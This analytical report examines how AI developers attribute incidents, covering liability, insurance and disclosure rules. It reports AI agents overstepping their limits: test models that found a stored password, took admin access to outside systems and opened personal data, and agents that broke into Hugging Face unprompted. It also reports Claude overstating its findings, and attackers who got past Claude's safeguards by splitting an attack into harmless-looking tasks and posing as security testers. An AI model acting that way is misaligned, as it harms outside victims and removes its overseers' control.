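Storm-0558's skill was a poor excuse for Microsoft, because the industry already knew the group. Investigators connected it to the 2009 attack on Google and to a 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. The board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address this kind of threat in their system designs, while Microsoft had not given it enough priority. The attribution to China therefore strengthened the case against Microsoft, because it showed that the attacker was known to target keys.

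The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Adam Shostack, in *CSRB Report on Microsoft* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called this a well-earned rebuke and thought the board had, if anything, given the company the benefit of the doubt.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation", according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024). *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (Smith, 2024) also described plans to make security part of staff performance reviews across the company. At the same hearing, Smith asked the government to create consequences for states that hack American systems, and The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines'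 needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as deflecting criticism while accepting blame. Accepting blame is compatible with asking for those consequences, because China can deserve punishment for spying even if Microsoft made the spying easy.

The same separation matters when an AI agent is involved. In the invented ministry case, proof that the neighbouring country's officers directed the agent would show who did it, but not what let it happen. The evidence for the two answers also comes from different sources. Google and the FBI could support Microsoft's attribution from what they knew of the group, but they could not examine how Microsoft handled its keys. Readers who know that a company was right about the attacker may be too quick to believe the rest of its explanation, which outsiders have had much less chance to test.

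### How the board worked, and what became of it

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The reasoning behind it was close to the argument about incentives. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argues that hacked companies have to manage their reputation, legal exposure and shareholders, so a proper review needs a body insulated from markets and changes of government. According to The Register, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that people who designed, sold or certified a failed system are unlikely to be keen to understand their own part in the failure.

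CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes how the board was set up. CISA's director appointed its members from federal agencies and private industry. The board could recommend changes but not order them, and it had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to answer voluntarily. Microsoft cooperated fully, in the board's view, but invoked legal privilege over the correction. The board's main leverage was that it could publish what it learned. In terms of the earlier decision rule, this raised the chance of exposure, and Microsoft corrected its error shortly before exposure became certain.

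A company with more to hide could have refused to take part. The Biden administration supported giving the board a limited subpoena power, with only its federal members voting on subpoenas. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 wanted the board to first become more open about how it chose its members and cases, according to CyberScoop.

Smith shared their worry about conflicts of interest. He told the House committee that it was "probably a mistake" to include people who work for competitors of the company under review, Federal News Network reported. The worry is reasonable, because a rival could use an investigation to damage Microsoft or learn its secrets. At the January hearing, Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, had called recusal a "bare minimum" in such cases, The Washington Times (2024) reported. CISA's rules already required recusal, with government ethics lawyers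 deciding.

The published list for the Microsoft review suggests that this worked. Of the twelve members who took part, eight were federal officials and the other four came from a bank, a think tank, Verizon and a non-profit security organisation. Heather Adkins, a Google executive who was active on the board at the time, is not on the list. The board still relied on rivals to some extent, because it compared Microsoft with other cloud providers partly by interviewing them, and they had an interest in looking better. Federal News Network reported that Herr answered the general objection by saying that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would not be useful, because it would know too little about the systems it was judging.

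The board lost its members before it could settle the argument. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating how Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group, had hacked nine American telecoms companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had served on similar committees, argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the dismissals contradicted past practice. Brian Harrell, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, considered them normal for a new administration, in Computing's *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

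A DHS official told senators in February 2025 that the board would return "at the right time". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that four Democratic senators demanded its immediate return in May, but that a Republican subcommittee chairman had already questioned whether its structure suited its job. No successor was publicly known by late November 2026. The White House announced cybersecurity measures that month, including hundreds of new staff for CISA, but neither Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) nor IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* mentions an incident review board.

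Government officials have explained major incidents themselves. Earlier in November, outages hit airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, the director of national intelligence and the FBI's deputy director told a House committee they had found no evidence of a cyberattack. They may well be right, but the director of national intelligence oversees the NSA, whose network had failed.

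## Who pays: California's AB 316 and Merck's NotPetya insurance claim

The review board had no power to make Microsoft pay anyone, though it could embarrass the company. Courts and insurers decide who bears losses that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and they must first determine what caused them. A developer's explanation of an incident therefore affects how much it pays as well as its reputation. Blaming a foreign state can help the developer in a lawsuit, but it can also lead its insurer to deny coverage.

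### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by an AI agent would most likely sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their loss. The duty is broad in California. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill by legislative staff, summarises the Civil Code as making people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" as well as for deliberate harm.

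The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a careful person takes the precaution when B < PL. Suppose checking the identity of every customer who runs long agent tasks would cost a developer $3 million a year and prevent misuse that does $100 million of damage. If the chance of such misuse is 2% a year, the expected loss is $2 million and skipping the checks is reasonable. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 million and skipping them is negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation, but evidence that states often misuse AI models raises the estimate of P, which can make it negligent to skip checks that once seemed reasonable to skip.

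Blaming a foreign state can help the defence dispute causation. American courts may treat a third party's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes an exception if the defendant should have realised that its carelessness gave someone an opportunity for such a crime. It makes another if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a warehouse with a broken lock can't escape liability to its customers by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft is what made it careless to leave the lock broken.

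In the invented ministry case, the developer could argue that the loss resulted from a crime by intelligence officers that it could not have foreseen, rather than from its own lax screening. If the agent acted alone, no third party committed a crime, so the developer would have to argue that the agent's autonomy broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the loss, which California no longer allows.

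### What AB 316 closes and what it leaves open

Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. Those cases are very different from espionage, but the law's wording is general. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and notes that some AI developers had tried to use the defence.

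The next subsection lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and other evidence on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) had no such provision when it was introduced in January. Senate amendments that September clarified which defences and evidence defendants could still use.

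Each of the defenses that AB 316 still allows can involve a foreign government. A developer can present evidence that intelligence officers directed the agent, that the developer could not have foreseen this, and that the officers bear most of the fault. AB 316 therefore makes it less useful for a developer to blame its own model in court, but blaming misuse by a state remains as useful as before. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this, and it would be odd to forbid a defendant from proving that someone else committed the crime.

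In the earlier decision rule, L_A (the loss from admitting that the model acted alone) was 100, L_S (the loss from blaming a state) was 40 and X (the added loss from exposure) was 300. With those values, a developer had an incentive to blame a state falsely if the chance of exposure was below 0.2. If losing the autonomy defence adds 30 to L_A, that threshold rises to 90/300, or 0.3.

But lawsuits also make a false story more likely to be exposed. A claimant can demand the prompts and logs and question engineers under oath, which a journalist can't do. A witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. The extra temptation is therefore strongest before anyone sues, when a plausible story about foreign spies might persuade a victim not to bring a claim.

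AB 316 also has limits. Even when a model acts alone, the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong by the developer. The statute doesn't stop the developer from telling the public that the model acted alone. In court, a developer can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent decided to break in, but it may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent with this task would break in. The statute preserves arguments about foreseeability, so judges will have to decide when such an argument is only the barred one reworded.

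### When misuse by states is foreseeable

When a developer blames a state, a claimant can make the good reply that developers themselves keep warning about states. A claimant's lawyer could read to a jury from Anthropic's registration statement for its planned sale of shares, filed in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the filing cites Anthropic's discovery in September 2025 of a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that people may get around its safeguards, that staff may disable them by accident, and that how it verifies customers depends on how they get access.

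This reply means the superseding-cause defence would rarely help a developer. A developer that screened its customers carefully wasn't negligent, so it doesn't need the defence. If its screening was careless, the defence is weak, because misuse by people such as foreign spies is the risk that made screening necessary. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2023, when the attackers' long record of stealing keys counted against the company.

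The defence is stronger for a small developer with no history of such misuse, or when the state did something unusual, such as stealing a copy of the model and running it on its own servers. Even then, a large developer would struggle to claim surprise. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft.

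Judges differ on how closely a warning must match the event for the harm to count as foreseeable. A developer may know that governments misuse AI models without knowing that one will use a particular account against a particular ministry. But if it publicises the spies it catches, perhaps to look vigilant, it also creates a record that later claimants can use against it.

The same is true of models that act alone. In its filing, Anthropic warns that its models could gain access to other people's systems against a user's intentions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. After that warning, the company could hardly call such an intrusion unforeseeable.

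### A culprit no claimant can collect from

If the court accepts that a state was responsible, the victim can rarely recover damages from that state. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign governments are immune from suit in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers certain injuries in the United States, but in 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it applies only if the whole wrong took place in the country. An American living in Maryland had alleged that Ethiopia infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls, and he lost because the people who planned and sent the spyware were abroad. In 2019, a federal judge in New York also cited immunity in dismissing the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the hacking of its servers. Another exception, for terrorism, mostly concerns countries that the US government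 has designated as sponsors of terrorism, which have not included Russia or China.

The victim is left to sue the developer, which has money and can't claim immunity. Defence lawyers like to blame someone who isn't in the courtroom, a tactic known as the empty-chair defence. A foreign government is convenient to blame because it won't send witnesses to contradict the developer's account.

How much a developer saves by shifting fault to a foreign state depends on the kind of loss. Under a rule California voters passed in 1986, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, but can still be liable for all of the economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Suppose an AI agent disables a clinic's records, a patient suffers $2 million of economic loss and $4 million of non-economic loss, and a jury finds the developer 25% at fault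 and foreign officers 75%. The developer owes the whole $2 million but only a quarter of the $4 million, for a total of $3 million. If the agent had acted alone and nobody else was at fault, the developer would owe all $6 million.

California's Supreme Court allowed a reduction of this sort in 1992 when the other party at fault was an employer immune from the claim. A court might not extend that to a foreign government, since the reasoning concerned a different kind of immunity. If a company suffers only economic loss, the developer can owe it the full amount however fault is divided. Such a company may have trouble suing for negligence at all, since American courts are reluctant to award damages for financial loss without injury or property damage.

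If courts decide that an AI model is a product, developers would have another reason to say that a human directed an attack rather than that their model acted on its own. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and a model that breaks into strangers' servers while doing a harmless task looks defective. The law on whether software is a product remains unsettled.

Liability law gives a developer a reason to blame a human culprit, but a criminal gang would do almost as well as a government. A gang's crime can also break the chain of causation, and a jury can also assign the gang most of the fault. Blaming a government has no obvious added advantage, except perhaps that the developer can call a government's methods harder to foresee. Insurance law treats gangs and governments very differently.

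### Merck's claim and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American drug maker Merck used the program, and its server in Ukraine had automatically downloaded the infected updates. NotPetya reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. It displayed a ransom demand, like ordinary criminal ransomware. It also infected large Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

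Merck had 26 property policies with $1.75 billion of cover. They covered all risks not specifically excluded, and the exclusions included "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia's military for NotPetya. The insurers raised the war exclusion in March, and most refused the claim in August, shortly after Merck had sued. Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022) summarises the insurers' position that the evidence established Russia's responsibility and that this settled the dispute.

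This time the insurers had the incentive to blame a state. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) records that they relied on Kroll, a consultancy working for them, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack. Merck disputed the attribution, although *NotPetya triggers war exclusion, insurers tell NJ panel* (2023) reports that most Western nations believed Russia was responsible. Each side took the position on Russia that would save it money, though that doesn't show that either argued in bad faith.

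The courts never had to decide who was behind NotPetya. In December 2021 the trial judge ruled for Merck because no court had applied a war exclusion to anything like these facts, and because the insurers knew that states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the exclusion's wording. When the appeals court ruled in May 2023, eight insurers remained in the case and $699,475,000 was in dispute.

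On appeal, the insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government action that shows ill will. The judges rejected this because an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, courts read exclusions narrowly, and this one required military action. It did not cover an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, whoever was behind it.

The judges compared earlier cases in which the nature of the operation mattered more than the identity of the attacker. In one, a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft burned down a milk-processing plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War. The insurer did not have to pay, because the aircraft had obviously dropped the flare in a military operation. In another, armed hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner after letting the passengers off, and the war exclusion did not apply.

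The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division declined to say which cyberattacks might still fall under the exclusion. The state's Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the argument. The appellate ruling does not bind courts outside New Jersey, and it depends on wording that insurers have since had good reason to replace.

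### Who decides attribution under the newer policies

In August 2022, before the appeal ruling, Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its insurers to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The requirement applies to standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. Each policy must also set out how the insurer and the customer will agree on which state was responsible.

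The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, had published model clauses for settling this question in stages. The main factor is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state. Until it decides, the insurer may rely on an objectively reasonable inference about who was responsible. If the government takes too long or does not attribute the attack, the insurer has to prove its case with other evidence.

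Under wording like this, if a developer announces in a press release that Chinese or Russian officers directed its agent, the insurer can quote the release as support for a reasonable inference and refuse to pay. The developer might do better to say that it doesn't know who was responsible. In the ministry case, the decision would rest largely with the victim's own government, which is already in a border dispute with the suspect, so neither the developer nor its insurer could expect an impartial judgment.

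But the exclusion has a high threshold, since stolen emails or a few days of disruption at an ordinary company would seldom impair a state's ability to function. An insurer could still argue that an attack on a foreign ministry or a power grid meets it, so the incentive not to name a state is strongest in the incidents where a wrong accusation would be most dangerous.

The developer's victims may also have cyber policies. If their insurers accept a state attribution, the victims could lose their cover for a severe attack and have to recover all their losses from the developer. That would give them a financial reason to challenge the developer's account, as Merck challenged Kroll's.

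Some insurers are also excluding losses involving AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for some kinds of professional and management liability. Under a broad AI exclusion, a developer would not gain coverage by falsely blaming a state, because its AI contributed to the loss whoever was directing it.

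| Explanation | In a California negligence case | Under the developer's liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| State misuse | Can help if the misuse was hard to foresee, and may reduce damages for pain and suffering | Can lose cover for a severe attack if the policy excludes state-backed operations |
| Criminal misuse | Can help in much the same way | Usually avoids the state-backed exclusion |
| The model acting alone | The model's autonomy is no defence, though unforeseeability may be | Can lose cover if the policy excludes harm from AI |
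| Negligence | Admits much of what the claimant has to prove | Often the kind of fault that liability insurance covers, unless an AI exclusion applies |

The last column assumes that the developer has insurance to lose, which may not be true of the largest companies. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It added that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic loss. Anthropic also had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company in that position can pay ordinary claims itself and has little insurance to lose by blaming a state. The war exclusion matters more to smaller developers and to the victims.

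### What developers must tell investors

Under a rule the SEC adopted in July 2023, a public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. The company doesn't have to name a culprit, so the rule itself doesn't pressure it to blame anyone early.

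The company can delay the report only if the US attorney general finds that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by up to another 30, then by up to 60 more in extraordinary cases involving national security. Any delay beyond 120 days would need special permission from the SEC.

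A developer that blames a foreign intelligence service seems more likely to get this delay, but it can ask for one without blaming a state. In 2024 AT&T received two delays after hackers stole records of its customers' calls and texts, and prosecutors later charged individuals, not a government, with the theft. The developer would also have to persuade the Justice Department, whose FBI agents could ask for evidence. Lying to them is a crime, so a company that invented a culprit would be foolish to ask for a delay.

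The rule is poorly suited to harm caused by AI agents. It defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. An agent's escape from a sandbox may meet this definition, but the damage the agent does to someone else's servers may not. State incident-reporting laws have gaps too. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that these laws may not have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face.

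A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter standard, because investors who buy in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. This removes much of the leniency that made weak accusations attractive, so under the decision rule a developer would need to be much surer of a state's guilt before naming it could save money.

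Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore shows how a developer explains its models' behaviour when errors are expensive. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV reports that in one session, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password and used it to get administrator access to an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

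Anthropic said that an error in a test run with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they had no web access. It also said that it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. Its explanation combines the own-model account with the negligence account. It did not blame a state for any of this, though the same document also described a separate case of misuse by Chinese hackers.

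The filing is weaker evidence of candour than it might seem. Anthropic had already reported three cases in July, although NDTV calls the incidents "previously undisclosed", so it was too late to blame a foreign actor for those three when writing to investors. The explanation also emphasises a fixable set-up error, much as Microsoft emphasised its crash dump. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic said the outside partner designed the tests, which may be accurate but also spreads the responsibility. The SEC does not vouch for the filing, and the cover page carries the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

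In his post on the filing, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic treated keeping its models under control as a mostly prosaic problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". His complaint concerns the tone of a document that lawyers write partly to prevent lawsuits, and other passages are blunt. Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If that is right, L_A falls partly on competitors, who would also be better off if the public believed a foreign state had been in control.

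## Anthropic's 2025 report of Chinese state hackers using Claude

On 13 November 2025, eleven months before it filed to sell shares, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign in which hackers working for China used its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations. This is the best-known accusation by an AI developer against a foreign state. Anthropic claimed that people directed Claude, that those people worked for the Chinese state, and that Claude did most of the work. Each claim rests on different evidence, and critics have mostly attacked the last two.

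### The campaign as Anthropic described it

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, closing accounts, and alerting victims and the authorities. It called the group GTG-1002, as it numbers the "generative threat groups" it catches misusing AI. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins but named no victims.

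The operators had built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked harmless, and gave them to copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It stopped at certain points for a person to approve the next step.

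Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. A shorter summary, published the same day under the same title, put the human part at perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. The summary said the company had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the full report stated this as fact. Neither document explained what high confidence meant. In American intelligence reports, the phrase usually describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, not the probability that the judgment is right.

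### Evidence that people directed Claude

According to Anthropic's report, the hackers chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, decided when Claude could use stolen passwords, and made the final decision on which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

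Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the program around Claude and that this was the hardest part of the operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that a person directed the final download of stolen data to the attackers' machine.

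Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it has not published the operators' prompts. But none of the prominent critics has suggested that Claude picked the targets itself. They complained instead that Anthropic had given the human hackers too little credit.

The group's working hours also suggest that people were directing the activity. Klein said the logged activity was mostly between nine and six, with none at weekends. An agent acting alone would have no reason to stop at weekends. These hours would be weaker evidence of outside hackers if a developer had something to hide, because its staff also work office hours and an agent they were testing might show the same pattern.

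### How much of the work Claude did

The estimate of 80% to 90% is hard to check because Anthropic never defined exactly what it was counting. It said it had considered the speed and number of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish the calculation. If time is the measure, the person in Anthropic's example did at most about 14% of the work (ten minutes out of 70) and possibly less than 1%. Neither figure includes the work of building the program. Anthropic's estimate is therefore plausible for the attack alone, but including the preparation would lower Claude's share.

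The count also includes work that was useless to the hackers. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene or which tasks AI had sped up.

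Some experts doubted that Claude could have done this much. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". His objection has become less convincing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Those agents were newer and more capable than the Claude models of 2025, so Tentler's doubt may still have been reasonable when he expressed it.

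Anthropic also mistakenly overstated Claude's speed. Its summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the correction at the bottom of the page. This was quick compared with Microsoft, which had taken more than six months to correct its crash-dump explanation, but the mistake did not reassure people who already thought the report was hype.

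### Evidence that the operators worked for China

The report gave no reasons for naming China, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what he would have expected China's Ministry of State Security to want. The hackers had also stopped work for a Chinese holiday, he said, and there was other evidence that he couldn't reveal.

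The infrastructure is potentially the best of these clues, because other companies could compare the group's internet addresses with their own records. The holiday and the office hours suggest that the hackers worked in China, or imitated people who did, but do not show whether a ministry or a private company employed them. The distinction is often unclear. In March 2025, American prosecutors accused employees of the Chinese company i-Soon of hacking on orders from Chinese ministries, and also of stealing data on their own initiative and trying to sell it to the government. "State-sponsored" describes the first arrangement much better than the second, and Anthropic has not said which it meant.

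Skill is weak evidence that a state is involved, although Anthropic's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated" might suggest that one was. In the same report, Anthropic says that the group relied mostly on free, widely available tools and that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

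Some experts thought it odd that Chinese spies would use Claude. The security researcher known as the Grugq, quoted in The Stack, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would probably have built its own system, and speculated that these hackers wanted Washington to notice them. A later discovery makes the choice less puzzling. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found servers belonging to a different group of Chinese hackers, who used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

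China denied responsibility. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the attribution "unfounded speculation" in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A guilty government would probably say the same, so the denial is weak evidence about whether the attribution is correct.

The most common criticism was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. In a separate post, quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he said the omission strongly suggested that Anthropic did not want to be called out. The Stack noted that Volexity, a security company, had included indicators a month earlier in its own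 report on hackers who used AI and had suspected links to China.

Beaumont also said that existing security software could detect the group's tools. If so, indicators might not have done much to stop further attacks, but they would have let outsiders check the overlap with earlier Chinese operations, which is the most important evidence for the attribution.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This is common and can protect victims and ongoing investigations. Some outsiders could therefore have contradicted Anthropic, and none has done so publicly. Their silence is only modest support for Anthropic's account, since they may have promised confidentiality and have little to gain from disputing the claims of a company that gives them intelligence.

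### Whether anyone has confirmed the attribution

No government or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution from its own evidence. Politicians repeated it, usually citing only Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote in a press release that "Anthropic assessed with high confidence" that the hackers had China's backing. Senators Hassan and Ernst also relied on Anthropic's report in a letter to the national cyber director.

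American intelligence officials had a good opportunity to endorse Anthropic's claim in March 2026 but did not. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026), as director of national intelligence, gave Congress one example of hackers using AI, an extortion campaign from August 2025 that she attributed only to "cyber actors". She did not mention GTG-1002. The agencies may have evidence that they prefer to keep secret, so the omission does little to weaken Anthropic's claim.

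MITRE, a non-profit that runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, used weaker wording than Anthropic. Its entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". A nexus is a connection, which could mean much less than state sponsorship. The entry cites the same reference for every technique it lists, so it records Anthropic's account and doesn't independently support it.

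Other documents stated the claim without its qualifications. Before a House hearing in December 2025, Anthropic's Logan Graham filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), which refers to "the CCP [Chinese Communist Party]-sponsored cyberespionage campaign". After the hearing, Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had said the targets were around the world. Anthropic's September 2026 report referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". Anthropic did not explain the softer wording, which may only reflect the report's style, since the report calls other state groups "suspected" too.

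Anthropic gave firmer support for another accusation in the same report. It accused a Russian-speaking hacker of spying on Ukrainian and European targets, and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This time Anthropic gave outsiders something to check: it published indicators of compromise and, WDBO reported, snippets of malicious code and prompts.

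Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had jointly made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies earlier that week. The three agencies have issued no comparable public statement about GTG-1002.

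### What Anthropic stood to gain

Daniel Card, a British security consultant, called the 2025 report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source AI models out of existence. LeCun had his own interest, since Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules. Still, it is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive. In the report, Anthropic advised security teams to try AI for defence and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. Publicising the case also makes Anthropic look vigilant and its model look capable.

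Anthropic also benefited politically. CyberScoop reported that the House committee commended the company for disclosing the campaign and invited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Graham appeared for Anthropic, and members focused on its report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that members readily connected the report with rivalry between the United States and China. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, attacked President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic had long argued for restricting such sales, so a Chinese culprit supported a case it was already making. It also had few Chinese customers to lose, since it does not offer Claude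 in China.

This goodwill did not stop the Pentagon from later blacklisting Anthropic. In August 2026 an American court ruled the blacklisting unlawful and found that the government had wanted to punish the company for refusing the military unrestricted access to its technology, according to LB.ua's *Російські хакери залучили ШІ Claude для автоматизації атак проти України* (2026).

The disclosure also had drawbacks for Anthropic, which had to admit that a false story about security testing had got past its safeguards and that Claude had then broken into real organisations. In its report, the company asked why anyone should keep developing models that people can misuse like this, and answered that defenders need them too. In Fox Business, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic's openness but said the incident showed that the race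 to deploy such systems was "fundamentally flawed". The disclosure also gave anyone who later sues Anthropic evidence that it could foresee this kind of misuse. The company could probably have kept quiet, because no victim had publicly connected an intrusion with Claude.

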